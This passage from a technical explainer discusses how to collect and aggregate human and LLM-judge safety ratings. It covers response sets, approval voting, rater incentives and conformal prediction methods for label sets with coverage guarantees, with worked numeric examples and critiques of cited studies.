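| People | 40% | 50% | 10% | "Safe" | 40% | 50% |
| Judge W | 40% | 50% | 10% | "Unsafe" | 50% | 50% |
| Judge Z | 0% | 60% | 40% | "Unsafe" | 40% | 40% |

Judge W has the same response sets as the human raters and differs only in its choice when both labels seem reasonable. Judge Z has quite different response sets, but its forced choices match the human ones exactly, so Z scores better on a distributional measure. If the team blocks a reply when at least half of raters accept "unsafe", it would block this one based on ratings from people or judge W, but allow it based on judge Z's. In the original example, Guerdan and colleagues say that Z accepts the second label ("safe" here) 60% of the time. The figure should be 100%, which strengthens their point.

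### How far to trust the experiments

The human response sets in these experiments are simulated. The datasets contained only forced choices, so Guerdan and colleagues assumed that a share of the people who had picked the negative label would also have accepted the positive one. They varied this share over the range they had measured in the LLMs, but people may fall outside that range. The experiments show that judges can look good on forced choices and perform badly in use, but the size of the loss among real raters is still unknown. The LLMs they name are now old, and newer ones may resolve doubts differently.

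For teams that already have forced-choice data, Guerdan and colleagues suggest asking raters for both kinds of answer on a small sample. Suppose 30% of the people who pick "safe" in the sample would also accept "unsafe". For a reply with a 60–40 vote for "safe", the team would estimate that

0.4 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 58%

of raters accept "unsafe". In the experiments, 100 to 200 of these paired ratings worked almost as well as complete knowledge of the relation between choices and sets.

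That result is probably too favorable because the simulated people had one fixed percentage for all items in a task, just as the correction uses 30% for every item. With real items, the percentage varies. The correction gives 65% for both replies A and B, when the true figures are 50% and 100%. It can improve an average over many items, but to distinguish contested replies like A from those like B, the team needs response sets for those replies.

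Where even a small sample is impossible, Guerdan and colleagues recommend the KL divergence. It isn't symmetric, so the result depends on whether it is measured from the human distribution to the judge's or the reverse. In the main text of their earlier version, they favor starting from the human distribution, but in an appendix caption they report that this direction performed poorly. A team should test both directions on its own data before relying on either.

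### What "reasonable" means to a rater

A rater could mark "unsafe" because she suspects it is the correct answer, because the policy can be read that way, or because she can imagine other people choosing it. The task's wording influences which of these standards she applies. In most of their response-set prompts, Guerdan and colleagues asked LLMs for all options that "could reasonably apply". Several of these prompts also mentioned "different plausible interpretations of the rating criteria", which invites a wider set. For the tasks about whether one sentence follows from another, they instead asked for "the correct categories" and warned that raters with low estimated accuracy might be disqualified, which invites a narrower set. Some of the differences between tasks may therefore come from the instructions.

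A change of format can also change which items look ambiguous. Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, had 33 graduate students rate chatbot responses from 1 to 5 and, at a different time, choose the better of two responses to the same prompt. Overall agreement was similar, but the amount of disagreement on an item in one format had a correlation of only 0.2 with the amount in the other, and the sets of highly ambiguous items had an overlap of 0.25. Only two people rated each item, so chance accounts for some of the mismatch, and the instructions left "quality" undefined. Even so, the items with split votes may not be the ones for which raters would mark several labels. A team that collects response sets only for split votes may miss replies where everyone accepts two labels but happens to prefer the same one.

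Stating the question exactly is safer. For a policy violation, the team could ask raters to mark every verdict a careful reader could defend from the policy's text, with a separate box for "I don't know enough to judge". For offensiveness, where the team wants personal reactions, raters should mark only the labels they would themselves be willing to give.

### Does a wide set mean doubt or knowledge?

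Research on approval voting, in which voters may approve several candidates, mostly treats a large set of approvals as a sign that the voter knows little. Allouche, Lang and Yger (2021), in *Truth-tracking via Approval Voting*, assume that every question has one correct answer and that people who know it approve few alternatives. For example, someone who hears a recording and marks Arabic and Hebrew as possible languages probably knows more than someone who also marks Persian and Turkish. The paper's voting rules therefore give smaller sets more weight, and on three image-labeling datasets they found the correct answer more often than a plain count of approvals did.

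One of their rules divides each rater's vote by the size of her set. Suppose five people rate the severity of a reply about mixing chemicals and mark {3}, {3}, {0, 1}, {1, 2} and {0, 1, 2}. A plain count selects 1, which three people marked. With the weights, level 3 gets 2 points and level 1 gets

1/2 + 1/2 + 1/3 ≈ 1.33,

so level 3 wins. That is sensible if the two confident raters know the chemistry, and harmful if they are merely overconfident.

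Assuming that one label is correct is a reasonable starting point for factual hazards, but it fails for reply B. With only two labels, a rater who marks both has approved everything. Allouche and colleagues exclude such answers because they carry no information about which label is true, but for reply B these answers are the evidence that the policy is unclear. A team therefore has to decide, before it combines the sets, whether it is looking for one hidden label or every valid label.

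### Paying raters to give honest sets

Raters can also mark every label to avoid thinking. In *Approval Voting and Incentives in Crowdsourcing*, Shah, Zhou and Peres (2015) point out that paid workers could tick every option and still collect their money. They wanted a payment rule under which a worker gets the highest expected pay only if she marks exactly the options she thinks have any chance of being correct.

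They prove that no payment rule can always get workers to tick exactly the options they think could be correct. Suppose a worker thinks an option has a tiny chance of being correct. If extra ticks reduce her pay, she can expect to earn more by leaving that option out. If they don't, she loses nothing by ticking every option.

Shah and colleagues get around this by assuming that a worker believes each option has either no chance of being correct or a chance above some minimum ρ. Their rule bases the bonus on gold questions, whose correct answers the employer already knows, mixed at random with the others. A worker loses her whole bonus if she leaves out the correct answer to any gold question. Otherwise, each incorrect option she ticks on those questions multiplies the bonus by 1 − ρ.

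Suppose ρ is 0.2, the full bonus is $1 and there is one gold question about severity. A rater thinks level 1 has a 70% chance of being correct and level 0 has a 30% chance. Her expected bonus is:

| Levels marked | Expected bonus |
|---|---|
| {1} | $0.70 |
| {0, 1} | $0.80 |
| {0, 1, 2, 3} | $0.51 |

She does best by marking both levels she considers possible. If she gave level 0 only a 10% chance, she would earn $0.90 on average by marking level 1 alone, so she would no longer have a financial reason to report her remaining doubt. Shah and colleagues prove that, under their coarse-belief assumption, this is the only rule that rewards honest sets while paying as little as possible to workers who tick everything.

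This scheme suits safety ratings badly because it needs gold questions with one known answer. If the answer key comes from a panel's majority votes, raters earn more by predicting the panel. A rater who finds both labels reasonable for a polite deflection, but knows that the panel always accepts such replies, earns the most by marking only "safe". A team could instead include some items for which a panel has agreed on every valid label, and pay raters for matching the full set, although the proofs of Shah and colleagues don't cover that case. It could also check for raters who mark both labels on replies that are plainly harmless or plainly dangerous. LLM judges aren't paid, but the same items would show whether a prompt leads a judge to accept too many labels.

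Response sets that include every label a rater finds reasonable may still take more effort to collect than single labels. Guerdan and colleagues expect them to reduce the effort on simple yes-or-no questions, since a rater no longer has to choose between two acceptable answers. With many options, she may have to consider each one separately. They did not measure this effort with human raters. They had to simulate human response sets because, in their account, existing evaluations of generative AI use forced choice. Few safety datasets contain real response sets, so a team that wants them will usually have to collect its own.

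### A response set has no coverage guarantee

A response set records only one rater's opinion, so it has no guaranteed coverage even when the rater is honest and careful. Combining several raters' sets produces a larger set, but the raters may all leave out the same label.

A team can measure coverage, the share of response sets that contain a trained panel's label. Suppose the sets contain it for 164 of 200 items, or 82%, and the target is 90%. The team could use the response sets to score each label by the share of raters who marked it, then record every label that scores above a threshold. Lowering the threshold adds labels and raises coverage, and the team can use items with reference labels to calibrate how low it must be. Telling raters to be more generous wouldn't reliably reach the target, because the team doesn't know how much wider their sets would become.

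## How can a set of labels carry a coverage guarantee?

Conformal prediction is a method for choosing the threshold so that label sets reach their target coverage. Its calibration set consists of the items with known reference labels. The raters who supply those labels may disagree, but the method is easier to follow if we first assume nobody disputes the labels.

The most widely used version is split conformal prediction, which Angelopoulos and Bates (2021) explain in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*. The team uses one batch of data to build its rating system and another to set a threshold. A version without the split makes better use of the data. But it has to refit the underlying model for every possible label, as Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024) note in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*.

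### From scores to label sets

The procedure has four steps:

1. Choose a score s(x, y) that is large when label y fits item x badly. For example, an LLM judge could rate each reply 100 times, and the score could be 1 minus the share of runs that return y.
2. Calculate the score of the reference label for each of the n calibration items.
3. Sort these n scores and take the k-th smallest as the threshold, where k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉. The brackets mean rounding up.
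4. For a new item, score every label in the label space and record each one whose score is no higher than the threshold.

Suppose a panel has rated 19 replies for severity from 0 to 3, and the target coverage is 90%, so α is 0.1. Then k is 20 × 0.9 = 18. If the five largest calibration scores are 0.55, 0.62, 0.70, 0.78 and 0.94, the 18th smallest is 0.78. A label therefore enters the set if the judge returns it in at least 22% of its runs.

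| New reply | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Label set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greets the user | 97% | 3% | 0% | 0% | {0} |
| Recommends tea for a cough | 46% | 42% | 10% | 2% | {0, 1} |
| Explains how to mix two cleaning products | 1% | 4% | 25% | 70% | {2, 3} |

With a lower threshold, some sets could be empty because no label gets a large enough share. The pipeline can then add the judge's most common label, which can only raise coverage.

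Each label also has a p-value, equal to (k + 1)/(n + 1), where k is the number of calibration scores at least as large as the label's own. For the tea reply, level 1 has a score of 0.58. Four calibration scores are at least that large, so its p-value is 5/20 = 0.25. Level 2 has a score of 0.90 and a p-value of 2/20 = 0.10. The label set contains every label whose p-value is above α. If the pipeline stores the p-values, a later user who wants 95% coverage can read off the set {0, 1, 2} without new ratings.

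The score used here gives the smallest sets on average, but Angelopoulos and Bates warn that it tends to cover hard subgroups too rarely and easy ones too often. They describe an alternative called adaptive prediction sets, which ranks the labels from most to least probable and adds up their shares until it reaches the label being scored. Level 1 of the tea reply would score 0.46 + 0.42 = 0.88.

### Why the sets reach their coverage

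If the panel also rated the new reply, its reference label would have a score that we could sort together with the 19 calibration scores. That score is equally likely to land in any of the 20 positions if the new reply comes from the same source as the others. The label set contains the reference label if the score is no higher than the 18th smallest calibration score, meaning it lands in one of the first 18 positions. The probability of that is 18/20, or 90%.

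The same argument gives a coverage of k/(n + 1) for any calibration set, as long as no two scores are tied. Because k is (n + 1)(1 − α) rounded up,

1 − α ≤ P(the label set contains the reference label) ≤ 1 − α + 1/(n + 1).

Ties can push coverage above the upper limit but not below the lower one.

The "+ 1" in the formula for k accounts for the new item, and it matters when there are few calibration items. With 10 items, a team that took the 9th smallest score would get a coverage of 9/11, or 82%. Using the formula, the team would take the 10th and get 91%. With only 8 items, k is 9, but there is no 9th score, so the team has to put every label in every set to keep the guarantee.

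The argument depends on exchangeability, the assumption that the calibration items and the new item could be reordered without changing their joint distribution. This holds when all the items are drawn at random from a single stream of outputs, but it usually fails when the calibration items are hand-picked hard cases or come from an older model.

The team must also fix the score before it looks at the calibration labels. If it tries two judge prompts on the calibration items, keeps the better one, and computes the threshold from the same items, the guarantee no longer holds. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* includes this problem as an exercise, with two prediction models instead of two prompts. The team should compare prompts on separate items.

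Angelopoulos and Bates point out that coverage holds even if the judge's scores are random noise, because the sets then contain enough randomly selected labels to meet the target. On a four-level scale with a 90% target, such sets would contain 3.6 labels on average.

Confident errors are a more realistic problem. If more than 10% of the calibration items never receive their reference label from the judge, those items all have a score of 1, so the threshold is also 1 and every set contains all four levels. These errors may be common. In *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration*, Mouzouni (2026) mainly builds conformal sets around models' answers to questions, but also reports that an LLM judge called once per answer approved 38% to 94% of the wrong answers.

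### How coverage varies with the calibration set

The 90% is an average over new items and over all the calibration sets that the team might have drawn. In practice, the team draws one set and keeps its threshold, so its actual coverage will be somewhat higher or lower. If the items are independent draws from one distribution and the scores have no ties, this coverage follows a Beta distribution, Beta(k, n + 1 − k). The result needs independent draws, a stronger condition than exchangeability. At α = 0.1, it gives these figures:

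| | 100 calibration items | 1,000 calibration items |
|---|---|---|
| Score used as threshold | 91st smallest | 901st smallest |
| Distribution of coverage | Beta(91, 10) | Beta(901, 100) |
| Average coverage | 90.1% | 90.0% |
| Standard deviation | 3.0 points | 0.9 points |
| Range for the middle 90% of calibration sets | 84.8% to 94.5% | 88.4% to 91.5% |
| Chance of coverage below 85% | 5.5% | Practically zero |

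Angelopoulos and Bates consider about 1,000 calibration items sufficient for most purposes. Even with that many, nearly half of all calibration sets give coverage slightly below 90%, because the guarantee controls only the mean coverage across calibration sets, as *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* (2026) emphasises.

A team that wants more certainty can choose a higher threshold. With 100 calibration items, using the 95th smallest score instead of the 91st gives at least 90% coverage for about 94% of calibration sets. With 1,000 items, using the 916th smallest instead of the 901st does so for about 95%. A higher threshold makes the label sets larger, and the increase is greater with 100 items, where average coverage has to rise to 94%, than with 1,000, where it has to rise to only 91.5%.

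### Why marginal coverage is weak for safety

Suppose 4% of a model's outputs are unsafe. A pipeline that records {safe} for every output has a marginal coverage of 96%, although it misses every unsafe output.

Conformal prediction can fail in almost the same way. Suppose a team calibrates on 1,000 replies, 40 of them unsafe, and the judge confidently calls all 40 safe. The reference labels for those 40 replies then have the 40 largest scores. The threshold is the 901st smallest score, so it comes from a safe reply and would be the same if the judge's errors on the 40 were worse. New unsafe replies of the same kind will get the set {safe}, and the pipeline will still reach its 90% target. A larger calibration set wouldn't help, because the calculation is correct but the team set its target for average coverage over all replies when it needed one for unsafe replies.

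Angelopoulos and Bates explain that no method can, in general, guarantee 90% coverage for each individual item without further assumptions. Coverage for each label is a more modest goal, but it addresses the most serious part of the problem for safety.

### A separate threshold for each label

Label-conditional coverage means that, for every label y,

P(the label set contains y, given that the reference label is y) ≥ 1 − α.

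To get this guarantee, the team groups the calibration items by reference label and computes a threshold for each group. If n_y items have the label y, the threshold for y is the ⌈(n_y + 1)(1 − α)⌉-th smallest of their scores. A new item's set contains "unsafe" if its score for "unsafe" is no higher than the "unsafe" threshold, and likewise for "safe". The team doesn't need to know the new item's true label, because it tests each label separately. The survey *Conformal Prediction for Natural Language Processing* (2024) calls this a case of Mondrian conformal prediction, which can also divide items by other features.

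The proof applies the same rank argument to one group. If the new reply really is unsafe and is exchangeable with the unsafe calibration replies, its score is equally likely to have any rank among theirs. Safe replies don't enter the calculation, so good results on many of them can no longer offset errors on the unsafe ones.

There is a minimum number of unsafe calibration items. The threshold exists only if ⌈(n_y + 1)(1 − α)⌉ is no larger than n_y, which requires

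n_y ≥ (1 − α)/α.

At α = 0.05, the minimum is 19 unsafe calibration items. With 18, the formula sets the threshold at the 19th smallest score, which does not exist, so the pipeline would have to include "unsafe" in every set. With 19, the threshold is the largest score, and a single odd item can determine it. Coverage of unsafe outputs then follows a Beta(19, 1) distribution with a mean of 95%, but about one calibration set in seven gives coverage below 90%.

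If 4% of outputs are unsafe, a team needs about 475 random outputs to expect 19 unsafe ones, and 2,500 to expect 100. The highest severity levels require even more. If 0.2% of outputs are at level 3, the team needs about 9,500 to expect 19 of them. *Class-Conditional Conformal Prediction with Many Classes* (2023) proposes grouping classes into clusters and calibrating each cluster as a whole when each class has few examples. A safety team could similarly merge levels 2 and 3, but the guarantee would then cover the two levels on average, and coverage for level 3 could still be poor.

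The team can include more unsafe items in the calibration set than occur naturally, because the guarantee only requires exchangeability within each label. But if people review only the outputs that the judge has flagged, the unsafe items in the set will be ones that the judge detects easily. The threshold will then be too low for the unsafe outputs that the judge tends to miss.

Label-conditional sets are usually larger. *Adaptive conformal classification with noisy labels* (2023) notes that marginal coverage is easier to achieve with small, informative sets when data are limited. Suppose the "unsafe" threshold at α = 0.05 admits the label whenever the judge gives it a probability of at least 8%, and 20% of safe replies also reach 8%. For 10,000 replies, 400 of them unsafe, the expected result is:

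| | Unsafe replies | Safe replies |
|---|---|---|
| Set contains "unsafe" | 380 | 1,920 |
| Set is {safe} | 20 | 7,680 |

More than 80% of the replies whose sets contain "unsafe" are in fact safe, but only 20 of the 7,700 replies recorded as {safe} (about 0.3%) are unsafe. That is probably a good tradeoff for a team deciding which outputs people should review. If missing an unsafe reply is the more serious error, the team can also set a different α for each label, such as 0.05 for "unsafe" and 0.2 for "safe".

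### Studies of LLM judges

Three recent studies put conformal sets or intervals around the scores of LLM judges. All three concern text quality, not safety, and use older, fairly small models, such as GPT-4o mini.

The broadest study, *Analyzing Uncertainty of LLM-as-a-Judge* (Sheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025), compared nine conformal methods at a target coverage of 90%. The judges were GPT-4o mini, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B. They rated 1,600 summaries from SummEval, 1,400 dialogue summaries, and four sets of about 200 reasoning problems each. People had scored all of these from 1 to 5. For the summaries, the reference value was the average of three people's scores.

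Sheng and colleagues produced intervals, such as 3 to 5, because they consider a set like {1, 5} hard to interpret. That is reasonable for rating a summary's fluency, but for safety a set with a gap could be accurate. A reply that is harmless as part of a story but dangerous as real instructions might deserve {0, 3}, and adding levels 1 and 2 would hide why the rating is uncertain.

*Robust Conformal Consensus* (Liu, September 2026) extends this work with a method that takes a weighted average of the endpoints of the three judges' intervals, then widens the result using a separate calibration set. The table compares three of the methods. CQR predicts a lower and an upper limit and then adjusts both, R2CCP predicts a probability for each part of the scale, and CHR searches for the shortest interval with enough probability. Each entry shows coverage, then the interval's width, which can be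 at most 4.

| Method | GPT-4o mini, coherence of summaries | Three judges combined, coherence of summaries | GPT-4o mini, reasoning (e-SNLI) | Three judges combined, reasoning (e-SNLI) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CQR | 93.2%, 2.87 | 92.6%, 2.75 | 96.6%, 3.04 | 96.7%, 3.00 |
| R2CCP | 89.6%, 2.62 | 89.8%, 2.44 | 84.0%, 1.75 | 85.7%, 1.75 |
| CHR | 83.0%, 2.41 | 83.5%, 2.24 | 72.2%, 1.36 | 71.4%, 1.33 |

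CQR reached the target on the reasoning problems only with intervals that spanned three quarters of the scale. CHR's intervals were much narrower but fell far short of 90%. Sheng and colleagues suggest that the reasoning datasets were too small for good calibration. That is probably not the whole explanation, because a small calibration set makes coverage vary more but doesn't lower its average. The results are averages over 30 random splits, so an unlucky split can't explain a coverage of 72% either. Sheng and colleagues also found that R2CCP's average coverage rose as the calibration set grew, which shouldn't happen in exact split conformal prediction.

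A more likely cause is that these methods fit a model to the judge's output before they calibrate, but Sheng and colleagues describe only a calibration half and a test half. If they used the same items for fitting and calibration, the calibration scores would be too small and the intervals too narrow. Whatever the cause, a team should use fresh items with known labels to check whether software described as "conformal" achieves its stated coverage.

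Moving the ends of the intervals to the nearest possible ratings raised CHR's coverage on e-SNLI with GPT-4o mini from 72% to 83%, with almost no change in average width. The calibration data also corrected for the judges' biases. For the fluency of summaries, the mean squared error against human scores was 3.9 for GPT-4o mini's raw scores and 0.44 for the midpoints of the R2CCP intervals.

Liu gives a proof that the combined intervals have at least 90% coverage, but CHR's 71% coverage on e-SNLI contradicts this. The combined coverages in the table are within about 0.3 points of the plain average of the three judges' separate coverages, which suggests that the final widening had little effect. Liu's single-judge figures match those of Sheng and colleagues, even though Liu describes smaller calibration sets. The study is therefore weak evidence that combining judges improves coverage.

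### Does a wide set mean a difficult item?

In April 2026, Gupta and Kumar (2026) used a simpler method in *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability*. They took 240 SummEval summaries, eight for each of 30 documents, and had four LLM judges score them from 1 to 5 on four criteria. The reference label was the average of three human scores, rounded to the nearest whole number. This hides disagreement among the people, since scores of 4, 4 and 4 give the same label as 3, 4 and 5. Scores of 1, 5 and 5 also give a 4, which nobody chose. With a target of 90%, the ranges across the four judges were:

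| Criterion | Coverage | Average number of labels in the set, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 92.8% to 96.1% | 2.82 to 3.17 |
| Coherence | 93.4% to 97.1% | 3.04 to 4.51 |
| Consistency | 94.2% to 99.6% | 4.48 to 4.98 |
| Fluency | 96.7% to 100% | 4.76 to 4.99 |

Every combination of judge and criterion met the 90% coverage target, but the sets for fluency and consistency excluded almost no labels. Coverage often exceeded the target by a wide margin because the scores are whole numbers, so the threshold can't rise gradually. Moving it from 1 to 2 can add as many as two labels to a set at once.

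Gupta and Kumar interpret the number of labels as a sign of how difficult a document is to judge. They recommend trusting the judge when a set has at most two labels and considering human review when it has all five. But their score is the absolute difference between the judge's rating and the human one, so the set contains every label within a fixed distance of the judge's rating. Its size varies only because the ends of the scale cut some sets short:

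| Judge's rating | Threshold of 1 | Threshold of 2 | Threshold of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or 5 | 2 labels | 3 labels | 4 labels |
| 2 or 4 | 3 labels | 4 labels | 5 labels |
| 3 | 3 labels | 5 labels | 5 labels |

For a given judge and criterion, two summaries with the same rating always get the same set, even if one is easy to judge and the other is ambiguous. A narrow set means only that the judge's rating was near an end of the scale. On a safety scale from 0 to 3 with a threshold of 1, a judge that overlooks a dangerous instruction and rates the summary 0 would produce the narrow set {0, 1}, so a reviewer who looked only at wide sets would miss the error.

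Gupta and Kumar support their interpretation with a correlation of 0.58 between set size and the judge's error across 1,918 ratings. Within single criteria, however, the correlation was 0.34 for consistency, 0.16 for coherence, 0.15 for fluency and −0.01 for relevance. Most of the overall correlation therefore seems to come from differences between criteria. Judges made larger errors on some criteria, which raised the thresholds and enlarged the sets for those criteria.

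They also found that different judges tended to produce wide sets for the same documents, with average correlations of 0.32 to 0.38 on three criteria and 0.10 on coherence. But judges that give similar ratings will automatically produce sets of similar size. If two judges both rate one summary 5 and another 3, both will give the summary rated 3 a set at least as large as the other summary's, whether or not it was harder to judge.

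Set size can reflect an item's difficulty if the score uses something specific to that item, such as how much the judge's answers vary over repeated runs. In the severity example, the greeting gets one label and the tea reply gets two because the judge's answers varied more for the tea reply. Even then, a consistently mistaken judge produces small sets. Angelopoulos and Bates suggest measuring coverage separately for sets of each size. If sets with one label contain the reference label only 70% of the time, the team shouldn't exempt them from review.

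### Evidence on safety ratings

Research that applies conformal methods to safety has mostly studied other quantities or simpler systems. *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs* (2025) estimates how many responses a model can generate before one is unsafe. *A Collaborative Content Moderation Framework for Toxicity Detection* (2024) combines conformal prediction with a toxicity classifier and estimates of annotator disagreement. Neither paper constructs label sets for LLM judges' severity ratings of AI outputs.

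*Kandinsky Conformal Prediction* (2025) provides the most useful evidence on calibration by label. It tested conformal sets on Civil Comments, using a small language model trained to detect toxic comments. With an average of 250 calibration comments per group, computing a separate threshold for each class kept coverage closest to the target across groups. Above 500 per group, the more flexible method the paper proposes did better. Both numbers are far above the minimum of 19, which only ensures that a threshold exists. People wrote the comments, so a team evaluating a chatbot would still have to measure how large its own sets become.

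## What is guaranteed when the calibration raters disagree?

When raters disagree about calibration items, teams usually supply the majority label for each item, and the split conformal guarantee then applies only to majority labels. Stutz and colleagues call this voted coverage. Aggregated coverage is instead the probability that the set contains a label drawn at random from the item's label distribution. If that distribution is the raters' vote shares, this is the probability that the set contains a randomly chosen rater's answer.

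### What majority labels leave out

Suppose raters are unanimous on 70% of items and split 60 to 40 on the other 30%. A pipeline that records only the majority label for every item has a voted coverage of 100%. Its aggregated coverage is

0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.88.

A team that calibrates on majority labels can't detect the missing 12 points, because its calibration set no longer contains the minority's answers. It would measure 100% coverage and think it had exceeded its 90% target.

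When every set contains only the majority label, aggregated coverage equals the average share of raters who chose that label. In the AURA-Eval ratings from Shang and colleagues, that share was 94% for the two-label question about whether an agent's action was safe, but only 80% for the four-level question about how far the agent had recognised a risk. Both figures are slightly too high, because the same three votes determine the majority label and measure agreement with it. Even so, single labels might well reach a 90% target on the two-label question, though they would clearly miss it on the four-level question.

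### From ratings to a label distribution

Stutz and colleagues propose Monte Carlo conformal prediction, which puts the minority's answers back into the calibration set by drawing labels at random from each item's label distribution. With forced choices, this distribution can be the vote shares, so ratings of 0, 1 and 1 give 33% to level 0 and 67% to level 1.

The dermatologists in their main study gave rankings instead. Each listed the conditions that seemed plausible, in order and with ties allowed, and left out the rest. A label in a rater's first tier gets one point, a label in the second tier half a point, and a label in the third tier a third of a point. Labels that share a tier divide its points equally. For three raters of the tea reply, the rule could work like this:

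| Rater | Ranking | Points for level 0 | Points for level 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, then 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| B | 0 and 1 tied | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| C | Only 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | | 2 (57%) | 1.5 (43%) |

The rule also works for response sets, because a response set is a ranking with a single tier. As a side effect, raters who rank more tiers have more influence. For example, Rater A hands out 1.5 points, and the others hand out one each.

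Stutz and colleagues don't argue that this is the best rule and leave the choice to each application. The guarantee depends on that choice. Aggregated coverage refers to the labels that the same kind of raters would give a new item, combined by the same rule, whether or not those raters are right.

### Drawing labels and setting the threshold

The rest of the procedure changes split conformal prediction only slightly:

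1. For each of the n calibration items, draw m labels at random from its label distribution.
2. Calculate the score of every drawn label, which gives mn scores.
3. Take the k-th smallest score as the threshold, where k = ⌈m(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉.
4. For a new item, record every label whose score is no higher than the threshold.

With 19 calibration items, 10 draws per item and a 90% target, the threshold is the 180th smallest of 190 scores. With one draw per item, the formula is the same as in ordinary split conformal prediction.

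Drawing one label per calibration item gives the full guarantee of 1 − α. Each calibration item then has one label from its distribution, as the new item would, so the usual rank argument applies.

Drawing one label according to the vote shares is the same as picking one of the item's raters at random. The guarantee for individual raters' answers would therefore hold even if only one person had rated each calibration item, provided that person was a random member of the population. More ratings per item would make the result steadier.

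With a single draw per item, chance can change the label sets. Suppose there are 100 calibration items, 30 of them split 60 to 40, and a judge whose scores always rank minority labels as the least likely. The threshold for 90% coverage is the 91st smallest score, so a minority label can enter a set only if at least 10 are drawn. The average is 12, but about 18% of draws give nine or fewer, and the pipeline then records a single label for every new item. Another draw from the same ratings could add second labels. With 10 draws per item, the proportion of minority labels varies much less, so this shortage almost never happens.

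Stutz and colleagues observed the same effect in their experiments. Increasing m reduced the variation in coverage, especially when the calibration set was small.

### Why several draws weaken the guarantee

When the number of draws per item, m, is two or more, each calibration item appears m times and the new item only once, so the full collection is no longer exchangeable. Stutz and colleagues can then prove coverage of only 1 − 2α, or 80% when the target is 90%.

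The proof uses p-values. If we take only the first label drawn for each calibration item, we get a valid p-value for each label of the new item. The second labels drawn give another valid p-value, and so on. The method averages the m p-values and records the label if the average is above α, which is equivalent to using the threshold in step 3. But an average of valid p-values isn't always valid.

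A made-up case shows how averaging p-values can fail. Suppose that whenever the first p-value is below 0.2, the second is 0.2 minus the first, such as 0.03 and 0.17, and that otherwise the two are equal. Each p-value is at most 0.1 only 10% of the time, as it should be. Yet their average is exactly 0.1 whenever the first is below 0.2, which happens 20% of the time. The method would wrongly drop the reference label in all of those cases. An old result about averages guarantees that the error rate never exceeds twice α.

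Monte Carlo conformal prediction is unlikely to produce such mirrored p-values. Its p-values all compare the new item with the same calibration items, so they should mostly rise and fall together. In the experiments, average coverage was close to 1 − α even with several draws. A team that needs proven coverage of 90% can set α to 0.05 and accept somewhat larger sets.

Stutz and colleagues also offer a version with a stronger guarantee, for which the team divides its calibration items into two parts. It draws m labels for each item in one part and a single label for each item in the other. It then calculates an averaged p-value for every item in the other part, which shows how such averages behave for labels that really come from the raters. For a label of a new item, the team finds the share of these averages that are no larger than the label's own. It adds a safety margin of

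√(ln(2/δ) / 2r),

where r is the number of items in the other part and δ is the accepted risk that those items are misleading. The label enters the set if the total is above α. If the items are independent draws, coverage is at least (1 − α)(1 − δ).

| Version | Guaranteed coverage at α = 0.1 | Effect of the random draws | Extra split |
|---|---|---|---|
| One label per item | 90% | Large | No |
| Several labels per item | 80% | Small | No |
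| Several labels with the correction, δ = 0.01 | 89.1% | Small | Yes |

For small teams, the correction can make the label sets too large to be useful. With 500 items in the other part and δ at 0.01, the margin is 0.073, so the pipeline drops a label only if its share is below about 0.027. Actual coverage would then be about 97%, and the sets would be larger. With fewer than 265 items, the margin exceeds 0.1 and every set contains every label. Halving α instead guarantees 90% coverage and should give about 95% in practice, so the correction is worth using only when the other part has more than about 1,060 items. Stutz and colleagues report coverage close to the target and no significant difference in set size with the correction, which is hard to reconcile with the formula unless they had a great deal of data or left out the margin.

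### The dermatology study

The main test used 1,949 cases and 419 possible skin conditions. Several dermatologists had ranked the plausible conditions for each case, and they often disagreed. The scores came from an image classifier, which placed the voted condition among its three most probable in 72.6% of cases. Stutz and colleagues set the target coverage at 73% to match.

Calibrating on voted labels gave an aggregated coverage of only 62%. Monte Carlo conformal prediction with 10 draws per case reached 73% on average over 100 random splits of the data. The mean set size rose from 2.66 conditions to 4.57.

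The additional conditions were sometimes important. Sets calibrated on voted labels could leave out melanoma, a dangerous cancer, even when dermatologists had listed it. The larger sets included more of the conditions the experts considered plausible, but sometimes still missed important ones. A 73% target allows many such omissions.

Voted coverage also increased, and the difference between voted and aggregated coverage stayed about the same. Monte Carlo calibration thus brings aggregated coverage up to its target by making the sets larger in general. A set of four or five conditions out of 419 is still informative, but on a four-level severity scale, a similar proportional increase could produce sets that exclude little.

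These results concern medical images, and expert rankings contain more information than typical safety ratings. But majority labels cause the same kind of shortfall in both fields, and Stutz and colleagues also saw it in artificial data whose true labels they knew.

### Contested items can still get one label

In the example with 70% unanimous items, single labels already give an aggregated coverage of 88%. Recording both labels for a contested item adds the 40% of raters whom the majority label missed. To gain two points, the pipeline has to do this for only

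0.02 / 0.4 = 5%

of all items. The guarantee of 90% then holds, although five of every six contested items still have a single label.

Monte Carlo calibration would produce this result. Minority answers make up 12% of the drawn labels, and the target allows the sets to miss 10% of labels. If the judge's scores vary a little from item to item, the threshold admits only the one-sixth of minority answers with the best scores.

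The guarantee still holds with a poor judge, but the result is less useful. Suppose the judge's scores for the second label are equally high on unanimous and contested items. The pipeline would then record two labels for one-sixth of all items. Coverage would still be 90%, but 70% of the two-label sets would be for items on which all the raters agreed.

Raising the target helps slowly. The pipeline has to record both labels for 17.5% of all items at a 95% target and for 27.5% at a 99% target. Only a 100% target would force it to record both labels for the full 30%.

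Stutz and colleagues found similar behavior in images containing up to two handwritten digits. The sets reached the 90% target, but the set for one image with two digits included only one of them. Aggregated coverage is an average over labels as well as items, so a set that includes only an item's more probable label still counts partly toward coverage. This suits a team that wants to predict individual raters' answers, but a team that wants the record to show every dispute needs a different target.

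### Calibrating on response sets

A team that has collected response sets can use them directly as calibration data. Each calibration item then has a set of acceptable labels, chosen by a random rater or agreed on by a panel, and the team has to reduce the labels' scores to one. It can use the score of the worst label, meaning the one the judge rates least likely, or the score of the best.

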